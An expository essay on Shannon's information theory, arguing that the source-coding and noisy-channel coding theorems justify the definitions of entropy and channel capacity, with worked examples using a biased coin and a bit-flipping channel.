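# Coding theorems as the justification of entropy and channel capacity

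## Entropy, capacity and what can justify a definition

Information theory is the mathematical study of how far people can compress messages and how fast they can send them reliably. It began when Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proposed formulas for the entropy of a source, which measures how much information the source produces, and the capacity of a channel, which measures how much information the channel can carry. He then proved that no scheme can compress a source's messages below its entropy or send messages reliably over a channel faster than its capacity, but that some schemes come as close to either limit as one likes.

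"Information" was an everyday word long before 1948, and many formulas could serve as measures of it. A sensible measure should be zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy meets both conditions, but so does the probability that one's best guess is wrong. That probability is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.1 for a coin that lands heads one time in ten, so by this measure a toss of the biased coin carries a fifth as much information as a fair toss, whereas by Shannon's measure it carries nearly half as much. Leditzky (2016) discusses the same two conditions in *Relative entropies and their use in quantum information theory* and acknowledges that many candidates remain.

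Kolmogorov complexity, one rival to entropy, is also measured in bits. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given message and then stops, and three researchers introduced it independently in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that the two measures can differ greatly. A source that emits only one of two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, yet both messages may be long, patternless texts with arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity. Why did Shannon's formula become the standard measure of what a source produces?

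### The communication model

Shannon divided every communication system into five parts. A source produces a message. A transmitter, or encoder, turns the message into a signal. A channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, carries the signal, and noise may alter it on the way. A receiver, or decoder, reconstructs the message and delivers it to the destination.

Shannon set the meaning of messages aside. He argued that what matters to the engineer is that the source selects the actual message from a set of possible ones. The designer cannot know in advance which message it will select, so the system has to work for all of them. Mathematically, a source is a set of symbols with probabilities. In English text, for example, E has a probability of about 0.12 and W about 0.02. Each letter in real text also depends on the letters before it. Shannon's theory covers such sources,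 but the definitions are easiest to see for a memoryless source, which picks every symbol independently and with the same probabilities each time, as in repeated tosses of one coin. A memoryless channel likewise treats each symbol independently of the others.

Rate and error probability measure how well an encoder and decoder perform. In compression, the rate is the number of bits the encoder produces per source symbol, and lower is better. In transmission, it is the number of message bits sent per use of the channel, and higher is better. The error probability is the chance that the decoder's reconstruction differs from the original.

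If a channel flips each bit with probability 0.1, sending every bit three times and having the receiver take a majority vote reduces the chance of getting a given bit wrong from 10% to 2.8%, but it also reduces the rate to one third of a bit per channel use. Encoders can also encode many symbols together as a block. The number of symbols in the block is the block length, and most of the theory concerns what becomes possible as it grows.

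### The formulas

The entropy of a source X is

H(X) = Σ p log₂(1/p),

where the sum runs over the source's symbols and p is the probability of each. The quantity log₂(1/p) is often called the surprisal of a symbol: zero for a certain outcome, large for a rare one. Entropy is the average surprisal, in bits. For a fair coin both outcomes have a surprisal of 1 bit, so the entropy is 1 bit. For the biased coin, heads has a surprisal of 3.32 bits and tails only 0.15, and the average is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 0.469 bits. (Shannon took the name from statistical mechanics, where a formula of the same form was already in use. In a remark from 1961 that Leditzky quotes, he recalled that John von Neumann had recommended the word because nobody knows what entropy really is, which helps in a debate.)

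Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once one knows Y. It is the average of the entropies of X given each value of Y, weighted by the probability of that value. When X is the input to a channel and Y is the output, Shannon called this quantity the equivocation. For example, if the sender feeds fair coin tosses into the channel that flips one bit in ten, each bit the receiver sees has a 0.9 chance of being the bit sent. The remaining uncertainty is therefore that of the biased coin, 0.469 bits.

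Mutual information is the difference between the two,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the average drop in uncertainty about X from learning Y. In the example it is 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits per use of the channel.

That figure may look low for a channel that delivers 90% of its bits intact, but the receiver does not know which bits are wrong. Shannon illustrated this with a channel that carries 1000 binary symbols per second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. Its rate is less than 990 bits per second, because subtracting only the number of errors ignores the receiver's uncertainty about where they are. Shannon also considered noise so heavy that the output is unrelated to the input. About half the symbols would still be right by chance, so subtracting the errors would give a rate of 500 bits per second, even though flipping a coin at the receiving end would work just as well. Subtracting the equivocation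 instead gives zero in this case and 919 bits per second in the original one.

The argument rules out 990 but doesn't establish 919, since other corrections would also give zero for a useless channel. At this point Shannon presented the equivocation only as a reasonable choice and promised to show later that it was correct.

Mutual information depends on the input as well as on the channel. If the sender feeds the flipping channel with tosses of the biased coin, it drops to about 0.211 bits. The capacity formula removes this dependence by taking the best case,

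C = max I(X;Y),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the input. Fair coin tosses turn out to be the best input for the flipping channel, so the formula gives it a capacity of 0.531 bits per use.

A further quantity, relative entropy, compares two distributions p and q over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q).

Relative entropy is the number of extra bits per symbol that an encoder uses when it codes source p with a code designed for source q. A code designed for a fair coin uses 1 bit per toss. For the biased coin, that is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per toss more than necessary, and the formula gives the same figure. This equals the capacity just computed because both are 1 minus the entropy of the biased coin. If the coins are swapped, the excess is 0.737 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although it is never negative and is zero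 only when the two distributions are the same. According to the encyclopedia article *Information Theory*, Alan Turing and Irving John Good used relative entropy in wartime code-breaking, and Solomon Kullback developed its properties systematically in a 1959 book.

Other quantities in the theory derive from relative entropy. Mutual information, for instance, is the relative entropy between the actual joint probabilities of X and Y and those they would have if they were independent. Shannon's 1948 paper uses "relative entropy" differently, to mean the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest value it could have with the same symbols.

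### Two ways to define a quantity

All the definitions above are formulas that turn probabilities into a number, and none of them involves a code. A quantity can instead be defined operationally, as the best result that any scheme can achieve at a given task.

Compressing tosses of the biased coin shows the difference. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails uses 1 bit per toss. An encoder can do better by taking the tosses in pairs and giving the most common pair, two tails, the codeword 0, and the other three pairs the codewords 10, 110 and 111. This uses an average of 0.645 bits per toss, and the best code for blocks of three uses 0.533. We can then ask how low the average can go, over all block lengths and all possible schemes, if the decoder must still recover the tosses. The answer does not depend on the definition of entropy, so showing that it is 0.469, the coin's entropy, requires a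 proof.

Capacity has had both meanings from the start. Shannon wrote that the capacity of a noisy channel "should be the maximum possible rate of transmission", which sounds operational, and in the next sentence defined it by the formula. By "rate of transmission" he meant the source's entropy minus the equivocation, so the definition itself involves no codes or error probabilities.

In his MIT doctoral thesis, *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory*, Feinstein (1954) separated the operational definition of capacity from the maximum of the mutual information. In his operational definition, each input sequence on a list of sequences of length n is assigned its own set of output sequences, with no overlap between sets. The receiver decodes by finding which set contains the output. A rate R is achievable if, for every error probability e > 0 and every sufficiently large n, there is a list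 of at least 2^(nR) inputs, each of which produces an output in its own set with probability greater than 1 − e. The capacity is the largest number such that every rate below it is achievable. Feinstein remarked that this defines capacity "without once mentioning information contents or rates". He added that one might guess that this number equals the maximum of the mutual information, and then proved it.

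The proof matters because the operational capacity might not have equalled the value given by the formula. Shannon described the natural expectation that pushing the error probability towards zero requires more and more redundancy, as in the repetition scheme above, so that the rate also falls towards zero. If that were correct, the flipping channel would have an operational capacity of zero, while the formula would still give 0.531, which would not correspond to anything a sender could achieve.

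Later writers have distinguished the two. *The Capacity of the Band-Limited Gaussian Channel* (1966), a Bell Labs paper, defines capacity as the highest rate of transmission with arbitrarily small error probability. According to the paper, proving that a formula gives this rate requires showing that every lower rate is possible and that no higher rate is. The first part is now usually called achievability and the second the converse, and together they make up a coding theorem. TU Berlin's online text *The Channel Coding Problem* explains that engineers need both definitions because the operational one gives the meaning of capacity but not a way to compute it, which the formula provides.

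Textbooks can make the connection look like a matter of definition. In *Elements of Information Theory*, Cover and Thomas (2006) say that entropy and mutual information "arise as the answers to fundamental questions", but admit that they often study the answer before the question. They define both quantities in the second chapter and present the theorem on channel capacity in the seventh.

### Three candidate justifications

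One possible justification for these formulas is the coding theorems. Feinstein wrote that when a definition claims to capture an intuitive notion, its reasonableness depends mostly on theorems that start from the new definition and end in concepts people already had. For example, someone who doubts that entropy measures information can still understand a claim about how many binary digits a message needs. Leditzky uses the same idea to choose entropy from the many candidates.

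A second answer is to state as axioms the properties that any measure of uncertainty ought to have, then prove that only one formula, or one family of formulas, satisfies them all. Grünwald and Vitányi first introduce entropy as the only "reasonable" measure that follows from first principles, and then link it to coding. Shannon also gave an axiomatic argument, but he saw the "real justification" of his definitions in their implications.

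The remaining answer is that practical success justifies the definitions, because people have used the theory to build things that work. Cover and Thomas list wireless communication, video compression, bioinformatics and web search among its applications. On this view, a theorem about infinitely long blocks matters less than the systems engineers designed with its help.

Entropy has coding theorems, axioms and usefulness in its favour, so nobody has to choose only one of them to justify it. The choice matters for a new quantity that has only one or two of these. This is why the case interests researchers who want a mathematical definition of agency or of optimization (roughly, how strongly a process pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high in some ordering), since they can also write down several plausible formulas for one intuitive notion. If the justification for entropy and capacity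 comes from coding theorems, a proposed measure of optimization may need a comparable theorem before anyone should trust it, but it may not if axioms or usefulness are enough.

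## The case for coding theorems: entropy as the limit of compression

The case begins with Shannon's 1948 paper, where he listed three properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have and stated that only the entropy formula has all three, apart from a free choice of unit. He wrote that this theorem and its assumptions "are in no way necessary for the present theory". He included it mainly to make some later definitions plausible, and said that their "real justification" would "reside in their implications".

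Shannon did not say which implications he meant. He could have meant the further properties of entropy that he listed shortly afterwards, for example that learning Y never increases the average uncertainty about X, which he wrote "further substantiate" the formula. Csiszár (2008) reads the remark differently in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*. He quotes Shannon's words about the real justification but finishes the sentence himself, saying that it resides in the "operational relevance" of the measures. He concludes that theorems demonstrating a quantity's operational significance, if there are any, are what justify calling it an information measure.

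"Operational relevance" is Csiszár's phrase, but the rest of the 1948 paper supports his reading. Shannon went on to present four theorems, all about what encoders can and cannot do, as the justification for a definition or for his interpretation of one. He introduced the compression theorem, for instance, by saying that he would now justify his interpretation of H as the rate at which a source generates information. He never made so strong a claim for the properties on his list.

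Nielsen (1998), in *Quantum Information Theory*, also favors justifying entropy by a coding theorem. He finds the usual textbook derivation from axioms appealing, but argues that there is "a better reason than axiomatics" for choosing the formula, namely that entropy measures the resources people need to store information. The source-coding theorem proves that H bits per symbol is the least storage that lets someone later reconstruct everything the source produced.

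### Typical sequences

Suppose a memoryless source emits n symbols, x₁ to xₙ. Because the symbols are independent, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of their probabilities, so its surprisal is a sum:

log₂(1/p(x₁…xₙ)) = log₂(1/p(x₁)) + … + log₂(1/p(xₙ)).

Each term on the right is a random quantity with an average of H, since entropy is the average surprisal. By the law of large numbers, the mean of many independent draws of a random quantity is very likely to be close to its average. The surprisal of a long sequence is therefore very likely to be close to nH. More exactly, for any small positive numbers ε and δ, once n is large enough there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the source emits a sequence with

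2^(−n(H+ε)) ≤ p(x₁…xₙ) ≤ 2^(−n(H−ε)).

Information theorists call the sequences within these bounds typical. Each typical sequence has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) of them. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), and their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, so there are at least (1 − δ) × 2^(n(H−ε)) of them. There are therefore about 2^(nH) typical sequences, each with a probability of about 2^(−nH).

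Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, gets the same number by counting arrangements. In a long sequence of n symbols, a symbol with probability p appears about np times. The number of ways to arrange the symbols in those proportions is a ratio of factorials, which Stirling's approximation turns into 2^(nH). The logarithm in the entropy formula therefore follows from counting sequences and doesn't have to be assumed.

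In 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten, a typical sequence has about 1,000 heads. There are about 2^4690 such sequences, a tiny fraction of the 2^10000 possible ones, yet the coin almost always produces one of them. The most probable sequence, 10,000 tails in a row, is not typical, because its surprisal is 0.152 bits per toss, while a typical sequence's is about 0.469. Each typical sequence is less probable, but there are so many that together they have nearly all the probability.

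### Why H bits are enough and fewer are not

Suppose an encoder has nR binary digits for each block of n symbols, a rate of R digits per symbol. By the source-coding theorem, some codes have an error probability that falls to zero as n grows if R is greater than the source's entropy H, but no code does if R is less than H.

To prove achievability, we choose ε smaller than R − H. There are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) typical sequences, fewer than the 2^(nR) available strings of digits. The encoder and decoder agree on a numbered list of the typical sequences. When the source emits one of them, the encoder sends its number and the decoder looks it up. When the source emits any other sequence, the encoder sends an arbitrary number and the decoder gets it wrong, but this happens with probability at most δ, which can be made as small as we like.

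The converse has to cover every possible scheme, including ones that make no use of typical sequences. It needs only one fact about a scheme, which is that nR digits can form no more than 2^(nR) different codewords. A decoder turns each codeword into one sequence, so it can reproduce at most 2^(nR) sequences correctly, whichever ones the designer picks. If R is less than H, choose ε smaller than H − R. Any typical sequences among those picked have a total probability of at most

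2^(nR) × 2^(−n(H−ε)) = 2^(−n(H−R−ε)),

which shrinks to zero as n grows. The atypical ones add at most δ. The probability of success therefore goes to zero, so a designer who tries to save even a small fixed fraction of a bit per symbol ends up losing almost every block.

The change is already abrupt for the 10,000 tosses. With 4,902 digits, or 0.490 per toss, the encoder can number every sequence with up to 1,070 heads, and it fails about 1% of the time. With 4,500 digits, or 0.450 per toss, the best possible code numbers the sequences with the fewest heads, but it has only enough numbers for those with up to about 942 heads. The coin produces so few heads only about 3% of the time, so the code fails about 97% of the time.

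Shannon proved in a separate theorem that the limit does not depend on how much error the user will tolerate. If we rank all sequences of length n from most to least probable and count how many it takes, starting from the top, to reach a total probability q, the logarithm of that count divided by n approaches H for every q strictly between 0 and 1. So a user who accepts failure half the time and one who accepts it once in a million times need the same number of bits per symbol in the limit.

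Shannon proved these results not only for memoryless sources but also for sources in which each symbol depends on earlier ones, as letters do in English, as long as any sufficiently long sample has the same statistics as the source as a whole. He estimated that the entropy of English is about half of what it would be if all letters were independent and equally likely, counting only patterns that extend over about eight letters. An ideal code based on those patterns would therefore halve the length of a text. If a source instead chooses one of two coins at the start and tosses only that coin from then on, no single sample represents both coins, and Shannon noted in an appendix that the limit then depends on q.

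### Codes that never fail

A code that compresses every block to the same number of digits must leave some sequences without their own codeword. Variable-length codes avoid this by using short codewords for probable symbols and longer ones for the rest. In *Data Compression*, Joudeh (2021) considers an encoder that gives each symbol a binary codeword and sends the codewords one after another with no punctuation. The question is how short the codewords can be on average if the receiver must be able to recover the symbols from the stream of digits.

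The easiest codes to decode are prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver knows at once when a codeword has ended. The lengths l of the codewords in such a code must satisfy Kraft's inequality,

Σ 2^(−l) ≤ 1.

To see why, we can put "0." in front of each codeword and read it as the start of a binary fraction. The codeword 10 covers all the numbers whose expansion starts with 0.10, an interval of length 1/4, and a codeword of length l covers an interval of length 2^(−l). In a prefix-free code these intervals don't overlap, and they all lie between 0 and 1, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, if a set of codeword lengths satisfies the inequality, we can lay the corresponding intervals side by side, starting with the longest, and read off a prefix-free code. A one-digit codeword takes up half of the interval from 0 to 1, so only a few symbols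 can have short codewords.

Other codes that the receiver can decode without ambiguity cannot be shorter on average, because they must also satisfy Kraft's inequality. Raising the sum in the inequality to the power k gives one term, 2^(−m), for every run of k codewords, where m is the total number of digits in the run. Since the receiver can always tell runs apart, at most 2^m of them have m digits, and together these contribute at most 1. There are at most k times the length of the longest codeword possible values of m, so the total is no more than that. If the original sum were greater than 1, its kth power would grow exponentially with k and eventually exceed this bound, which grows only in proportion to k.

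The limit on the average length L = Σ p l follows from Kraft's inequality. Let K be the sum of 2^(−l) over all codewords, and let q = 2^(−l)/K, so that the values of q add up to 1 like probabilities. A little algebra gives

L − H = D(p‖q) + log₂(1/K).

The last term cannot be negative because K is at most 1, and the relative entropy cannot be negative either. Nielsen derives the second fact from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1. Substituting x = q/p and averaging over the source's symbols gives Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ(q − p) ≤ 0, and the relative entropy is the negative of the first sum, in different units. Roos (2007), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, credits the nonnegativity of relative entropy to the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, as people often do, although Csiszár could not confirm that it appears in Gibbs's works. Since neither term can be negative, L is at least H.

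A simple code comes close to this bound. Give each symbol a codeword of length log₂(1/p), rounded up to a whole number. Then 2^(−l) is at most p for every symbol, so the lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality and a prefix-free code with these lengths exists. Rounding up adds less than one digit to each codeword. The best code therefore satisfies

H ≤ L < H + 1.

An excess of up to one digit per symbol can be large compared with H, but the encoder can spread it out by treating a block of n symbols as one large symbol. The entropy of the block is nH, so the average length per original symbol lies between H and H + 1/n.

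Shannon obtained this 1/n by building the codewords directly, without Kraft's inequality. He arranged the messages in order of decreasing probability and computed for each one the total probability of the messages before it. He wrote that total as a binary fraction and kept just enough digits to distinguish it from later totals. He noted that Robert Fano had independently found substantially the same method.

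He stated the theorem in terms of transmission. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a noiseless channel has a capacity of C bits per second, an encoder can send symbols at an average rate as close to C/H per second as one likes, but no faster than C/H. He had defined C for a noiseless channel as the logarithm of the number of possible signals of duration T, divided by T, in the limit of large T. A channel that carries 1,000 binary digits per second has a capacity of 1,000 bits per second, so it can deliver up to about 2,132 tosses of the biased coin per second. An encoder that uses one digit per toss delivers only 1,000.

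### Two sources

Shannon illustrated the theorem with a memoryless source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

The total probabilities before each letter are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8. In binary these are 0.0, 0.10, 0.110 and 0.111, so Shannon's method gives the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their average length is also 1.75 digits. The code meets the limit exactly without long blocks because every probability is a power of 1/2, so no length needs rounding.

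The digits of a codeword can also stand for answers to yes-or-no questions. To identify a letter from this source, someone can ask whether it is A, then whether it is B, then whether it is C, and will need 1.75 questions on average. Many writers explain entropy as the smallest average number of such questions needed. Timpson doubts that this is a separate interpretation, since it seems either to restate compression or to describe how much one expects to learn from the outcome.

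The biased coin is harder to compress because its probabilities are not powers of 1/2. Encoding one toss at a time saves nothing, since each outcome needs at least one digit. Longer blocks can be encoded with Huffman's method, which repeatedly merges the two least probable items into one until only one is left. The codewords are then read off the resulting tree. *Source Coding and Lossless Compression* (Chandak, 2026) describes this as the prefix-free method that gives the shortest average length.

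With blocks of three tosses, three tails have a probability of 0.729 and get a one-digit codeword. The three blocks with a single head each have a probability of 0.081 and get three digits, and the remaining four blocks get five digits. The average is 0.729 × 1 + 0.243 × 3 + 0.028 × 5 = 1.598 digits per block, or 0.533 per toss. The same calculation for other block lengths gives the following figures, shown alongside the general guarantee of H + 1/n.

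| Tosses per block | Codewords | Huffman code, bits per toss | H + 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.469 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.533 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.493 | 0.719 |

The Huffman codes do much better than the guarantee, and with four tosses per block they are already within about 5% of 0.469. But each extra toss doubles the number of codewords, and the encoder has to wait for the whole block before it can send anything. Shannon acknowledged that nearly ideal coding generally requires a long delay.

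### The cost of the wrong distribution

A designer who is mistaken about the source will choose the wrong lengths. Suppose the designer believes that the symbols have probabilities q and gives each one a codeword of length log₂(1/q), when the true probabilities are p. The average length is then

Σ p log₂(1/q) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q) = H + D(p‖q).

The excess over the entropy is the relative entropy. If the lengths are not whole numbers, rounding them up adds less than one digit per block, which is negligible per symbol when the blocks are long.

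Suppose someone applies Shannon's code backwards, so that A gets 111, B gets 110, C gets 10 and D gets 0. These codewords would be right if A and B each had probability 1/8, C 1/4 and D 1/2. With the true probabilities, the average length is 2.625 digits instead of 1.75, and the difference of 0.875 is the relative entropy between the two distributions. Not compressing at all would be better, since four letters need only two digits each. If q is zero for a symbol that does occur, the formula gives an infinite excess length, which corresponds to having no codeword for that symbol.

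The equation for L − H in the proof above has the same meaning. Every set of codeword lengths is ideal for some distribution q. A code's average length exceeds the entropy by the number of extra bits due to the mismatch between q and the true distribution, plus log₂(1/K) bits if the Kraft sum K is less than 1.

### A task and a limit

The theorem can settle the disagreement between entropy and the probability of a wrong guess, which is only a fifth as large for the biased coin as for a fair one. In the limit of long blocks, 10,000 tosses of the biased coin need about 4,690 binary digits, as many as 4,690 fair tosses. If a biased toss carried only a fifth as much information as a fair toss, 2,000 digits would be enough, but by the converse, a decoder given 2,000 digits would almost never recover the sequence.

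Joudeh's question about the shortest codewords does not mention entropy, but it assumes that codewords should be judged by their length, and the answer might be different under another criterion. Timpson says H is appropriately called a measure of information because it is the limit of compression, but he restricts what the name implies. H describes a source, a single letter has H bits associated with it only as part of a long typical sequence, and the bits are not units of meaning.

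The limit also depends on which probabilities describe the source. Shannon gave the example of a machine that computes the digits of π. Its entropy is zero and no channel is necessary, because a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits. If that is impractical, the engineer can treat the digits as random and design a system that could send any sequence of them. The relevant entropy is then that of a random source. Farnoud explains that, once the probabilities are fixed, the limit is the same whatever algorithm one uses and however much computing power one has. The proof works by counting codewords and assumes nothing about how they are chosen, so it also applies to methods that have not been invented yet.

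## The case for coding theorems: capacity as the limit of reliable transmission

Compression removes redundancy from a message. To protect the message from noise, a sender has to add some back, and perfect protection seems at first to require an unlimited amount.

On a memoryless channel that flips each bit with probability 0.11, the repetition scheme described earlier reduces the chance of error per bit to 0.034 with three copies of each bit, at a rate of 1/3, and to 0.011 with five copies, at a rate of 1/5. Long messages need many more copies because every bit has to be decoded correctly. For a message of 1,000 bits to arrive intact 99% of the time, the sender needs 19 copies of each bit, and for a message of a million bits about 33. Greater reliability always requires more copies, so the rate seems to fall towards zero.

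Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem shows that, at any fixed rate below capacity, a sender can make the error probability as small as desired by using longer blocks. For example, consider a binary channel that flips each bit independently with probability 0.11. The entropy of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time is almost exactly 0.5 bits, so the channel's capacity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits per use. A sender transmitting at a rate of 0.49 can therefore reduce the error probability to one in a billion without lowering the rate, if the blocks are long enough. No scheme is reliable at any rate above 0.5. Shannon called these results "the main justification for the definition of C", where C is the capacity.

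### What the noise costs

Before proving the theorem, Shannon returned to the equivocation, the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender transmitted. So far he had only called it a reasonable thing to subtract. He imagined an observer who sees both the original message and the receiver's version, and can send corrections over a separate channel. The observer can correct all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors if the capacity of this correction channel equals the equivocation, but not if it is any smaller.

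On the flipping channel, the observer only has to report which bits are wrong. The report looks like a series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 11% of the time, so by the compression theorem it takes about 0.5 digits per bit. For 1,000 bits, the observer needs about 500 digits, even though only about 110 bits arrive wrong. In the earlier example of a channel that gets 1 symbol in 100 wrong, the corrections take 81 bits per 1,000 symbols, so the right figure is 919, not 990. Shannon wrote that this result justified the equivocation as "the unique appropriate measure" of what is missing.

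It does not yet show that anyone can send 0.5 bits per use, because real systems have no such observer. The sender has to add the redundancy before knowing which bits the noise will flip, and send it through the same noisy channel as the message.

### A random codebook

Shannon calculated the average performance of randomly chosen codes and showed that it is good, which proves that good codes exist without constructing one. Later textbooks usually present the argument as follows.

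Take the input distribution that gives the maximum in the capacity formula, so that I(X;Y) = C. Let H(X,Y) be the joint entropy, which is the entropy of the input and output treated as a single symbol. Mutual information then has a second form,

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

which Shannon interpreted as the number of bits that the input and output have in common.

Suppose the sender wants a rate R below C. For block length n, that takes 2^(nR) codewords, one for each message. We draw every symbol of every codeword independently from the chosen input distribution. For the flipping channel, this means tossing a fair coin for each digit. The encoder and decoder both get a copy of the resulting list, called the codebook. To send message w, the encoder transmits codeword w.

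The decoder receives a sequence y and searches the codebook for a codeword x that is jointly typical with it, meaning that the surprisals of x, y and the pair are within nε of nH(X), nH(Y) and nH(X,Y), respectively. For the flipping channel, the first two conditions always hold, because every sequence of n fair tosses has a surprisal of exactly n bits. The third holds when x and y differ in about 11% of their positions. If exactly one codeword meets the conditions, the decoder chooses it. If none or several do, we count an error.

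The decoder can fail because the true codeword is not jointly typical with y. On the flipping channel, this happens when the noise flips unusually many or few bits. By the law of large numbers, this has probability at most δ once n is large enough, as with typical sequences from a source.

It can also fail because a wrong codeword happens to be jointly typical with y. We drew the wrong codewords independently of the true one, so they have nothing to do with y. The probability that a given wrong codeword is x while the output is y is therefore just the product of their separate probabilities. For a jointly typical pair, that product is at most 2^(−n(H(X)−ε)) × 2^(−n(H(Y)−ε)). There are at most 2^(n(H(X,Y)+ε)) such pairs, by the same counting argument as in compression. The probability that a given wrong codeword passes the test is therefore at most

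2^(n(H(X,Y)+ε)) × 2^(−n(H(X)−ε)) × 2^(−n(H(Y)−ε)) = 2^(−n(C−3ε)).

Mutual information enters the proof here, as the exponent in the chance that an unrelated codeword looks like the right one. There are fewer than 2^(nR) wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them passes is at most

2^(−n(C−R−3ε)).

If we choose ε smaller than a third of C − R, this term shrinks to zero as n grows. The total error probability is at most this term plus δ, and we can make both as small as we like.

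That figure is an average over all the codebooks we might have drawn. If the average error probability is at most e, at least one codebook has an error probability of at most e. The sender and receiver can agree on that codebook once and use it from then on, so the finished code involves no randomness. Shannon pointed out that good codebooks are common. If the average error probability is one in 10,000, for example, at least 99% of codebooks have an error probability of 1% or less.

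A codebook with a low average error probability over messages can still have a few bad codewords. If the designer discards the worse half of the codewords, each remaining one has an error probability of at most twice the original average, and the smaller list reduces the rate by only 1/n bits. Feinstein's operational definition of capacity requires this kind of list, in which every input is reliable.

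Suppose the sender uses the flipping channel 10,000 times to transmit 4,500 bits, a rate of 0.45, and the decoder accepts any codeword that differs from the output in at most 1,200 positions. The noise flips about 1,100 bits on average, and the chance that it flips more than 1,200 is less than 0.1%. Fewer than 2^5294 of the 2^10000 possible sequences lie within 1,200 flips of the output, so any particular wrong codeword, chosen at random, is among them with probability below 2^(−4706). With 2^4500 codewords, the chance that the decoder accepts any wrong one is below 2^(−206). The average random code therefore fails in fewer than one block in 1,000. In the same 10,000 uses, a sender who repeats each bit three times delivers only 3,333 bits, and about 112 of them are wrong.

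No machine could store or search 2^4500 codewords. Shannon admitted that following the method of the proof is generally impractical, and that nobody had explicitly described codes that approach the limit, except in some trivial cases and limiting situations. He suspected that this was related to the difficulty of constructing a good imitation of a random sequence. Engineers later found practical codes that come close to capacity, but the theorem didn't depend on them, because it claims only that such codes exist.

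### Why no code does better

Shannon's own proof of the converse takes only a few lines. Suppose a source produces C + a bits per second, and some encoding makes the equivocation less than a. Then the entropy minus the equivocation would be greater than C, which is impossible because C is defined as the maximum of this difference. The equivocation must therefore be at least a.

On its own, this mostly restates the definition of C. Equivocation is part of the formula, so someone who doubts that the formula measures anything has no reason to care that the equivocation must be large. The converse becomes convincing only when it puts a lower bound on the receiver's error rate. In proving the result about corrections, Shannon asserted that errors cannot be arbitrarily rare if some uncertainty remains. The usual modern proof makes this connection exact with two inequalities.

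Let W be the message, which is equally likely to be any of 2^(nR) possibilities. Let Xⁿ be the codeword of length n and Yⁿ the channel's output. The decoder guesses W from Yⁿ and is wrong with probability P. Fano's inequality, which takes its name from the Robert Fano of the previous section, says that

H(W|Yⁿ) ≤ 1 + P × nR.

To see why, imagine a helper who knows the message and must explain it to someone who has only the output. The helper first says whether the decoder's guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability P, the helper also names the correct message, which takes at most nR bits. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the output cannot exceed the average length of this explanation, so if errors are rare, the equivocation per symbol must be small.

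The data-processing inequality says that no processing of a signal can increase the information it carries about its origin. The message affects the output only through the codeword, so

I(W;Yⁿ) ≤ I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ).

The proof compares two orders of learning the message W and the codeword Xⁿ. Learning the codeword first gives I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) of information about the output Yⁿ, and the message then adds nothing, because once the codeword is known, the output depends only on the noise. Learning the message first gives I(W;Yⁿ), and the codeword may then add more. The total is the same in either order, so I(W;Yⁿ) cannot exceed I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ).

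A memoryless channel in turn limits I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) to nC bits. Because mutual information is symmetric, it equals the entropy of the output minus the entropy that the noise alone contributes. The entropy of the output block is at most the sum of the entropies of its symbols. The noise affects each symbol separately, so its contributions add up. I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) is therefore at most the sum of the mutual information over n separate uses, each of which carries at most C bits.

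The entropy of the message is nR. It is also the sum of what the output reveals about the message and what it leaves uncertain, so

nR = I(W;Yⁿ) + H(W|Yⁿ) ≤ nC + 1 + P × nR.

Rearranging this gives

P ≥ 1 − C/R − 1/(nR).

If R is greater than C, the right-hand side approaches a positive number as n grows, so no sequence of codes can bring the error probability to zero. The proof holds for any encoder and decoder.

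For the flipping channel at a rate of 0.55, the inequality implies that the receiver must get at least about 9% of long blocks wrong. Counting shows that the actual error rate is much higher. With 10,000 uses there are 2^5500 messages and 2^10000 possible outputs, so the decoder can assign an average of 2^4500 outputs to each message, and can correct at most about that many patterns of flips. This is the same count as in the compression example where the encoder had 4,500 digits for 10,000 tosses. The decoder does best by correcting the patterns with the fewest flips, those with up to about 942, but fewer than one block in a million has so few. Almost no blocks can therefore be decoded correctly at a rate of 0.55, although nearly all can be at 0.45.

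Shannon expressed this sharp change in another theorem. Suppose the sender uses equally likely signals of duration T, and N is the largest number of signals for which the receiver can identify the one sent with an error probability of at most q. As T grows, (log N)/T approaches C for every q strictly between 0 and 1. Shannon had defined the capacity of a noiseless channel in the same way, except that he counted all possible signals instead of only those the receiver can tell apart.

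Shannon's proofs left gaps that later mathematicians, Feinstein among them, filled.

### A code that meets capacity exactly

Most codes only approach the limit, but Shannon gave one example that reaches it with a block length of seven. The channel carries binary digits and is not memoryless. In every block of seven digits, either all arrive correctly or exactly one is wrong, and these eight cases are equally likely.

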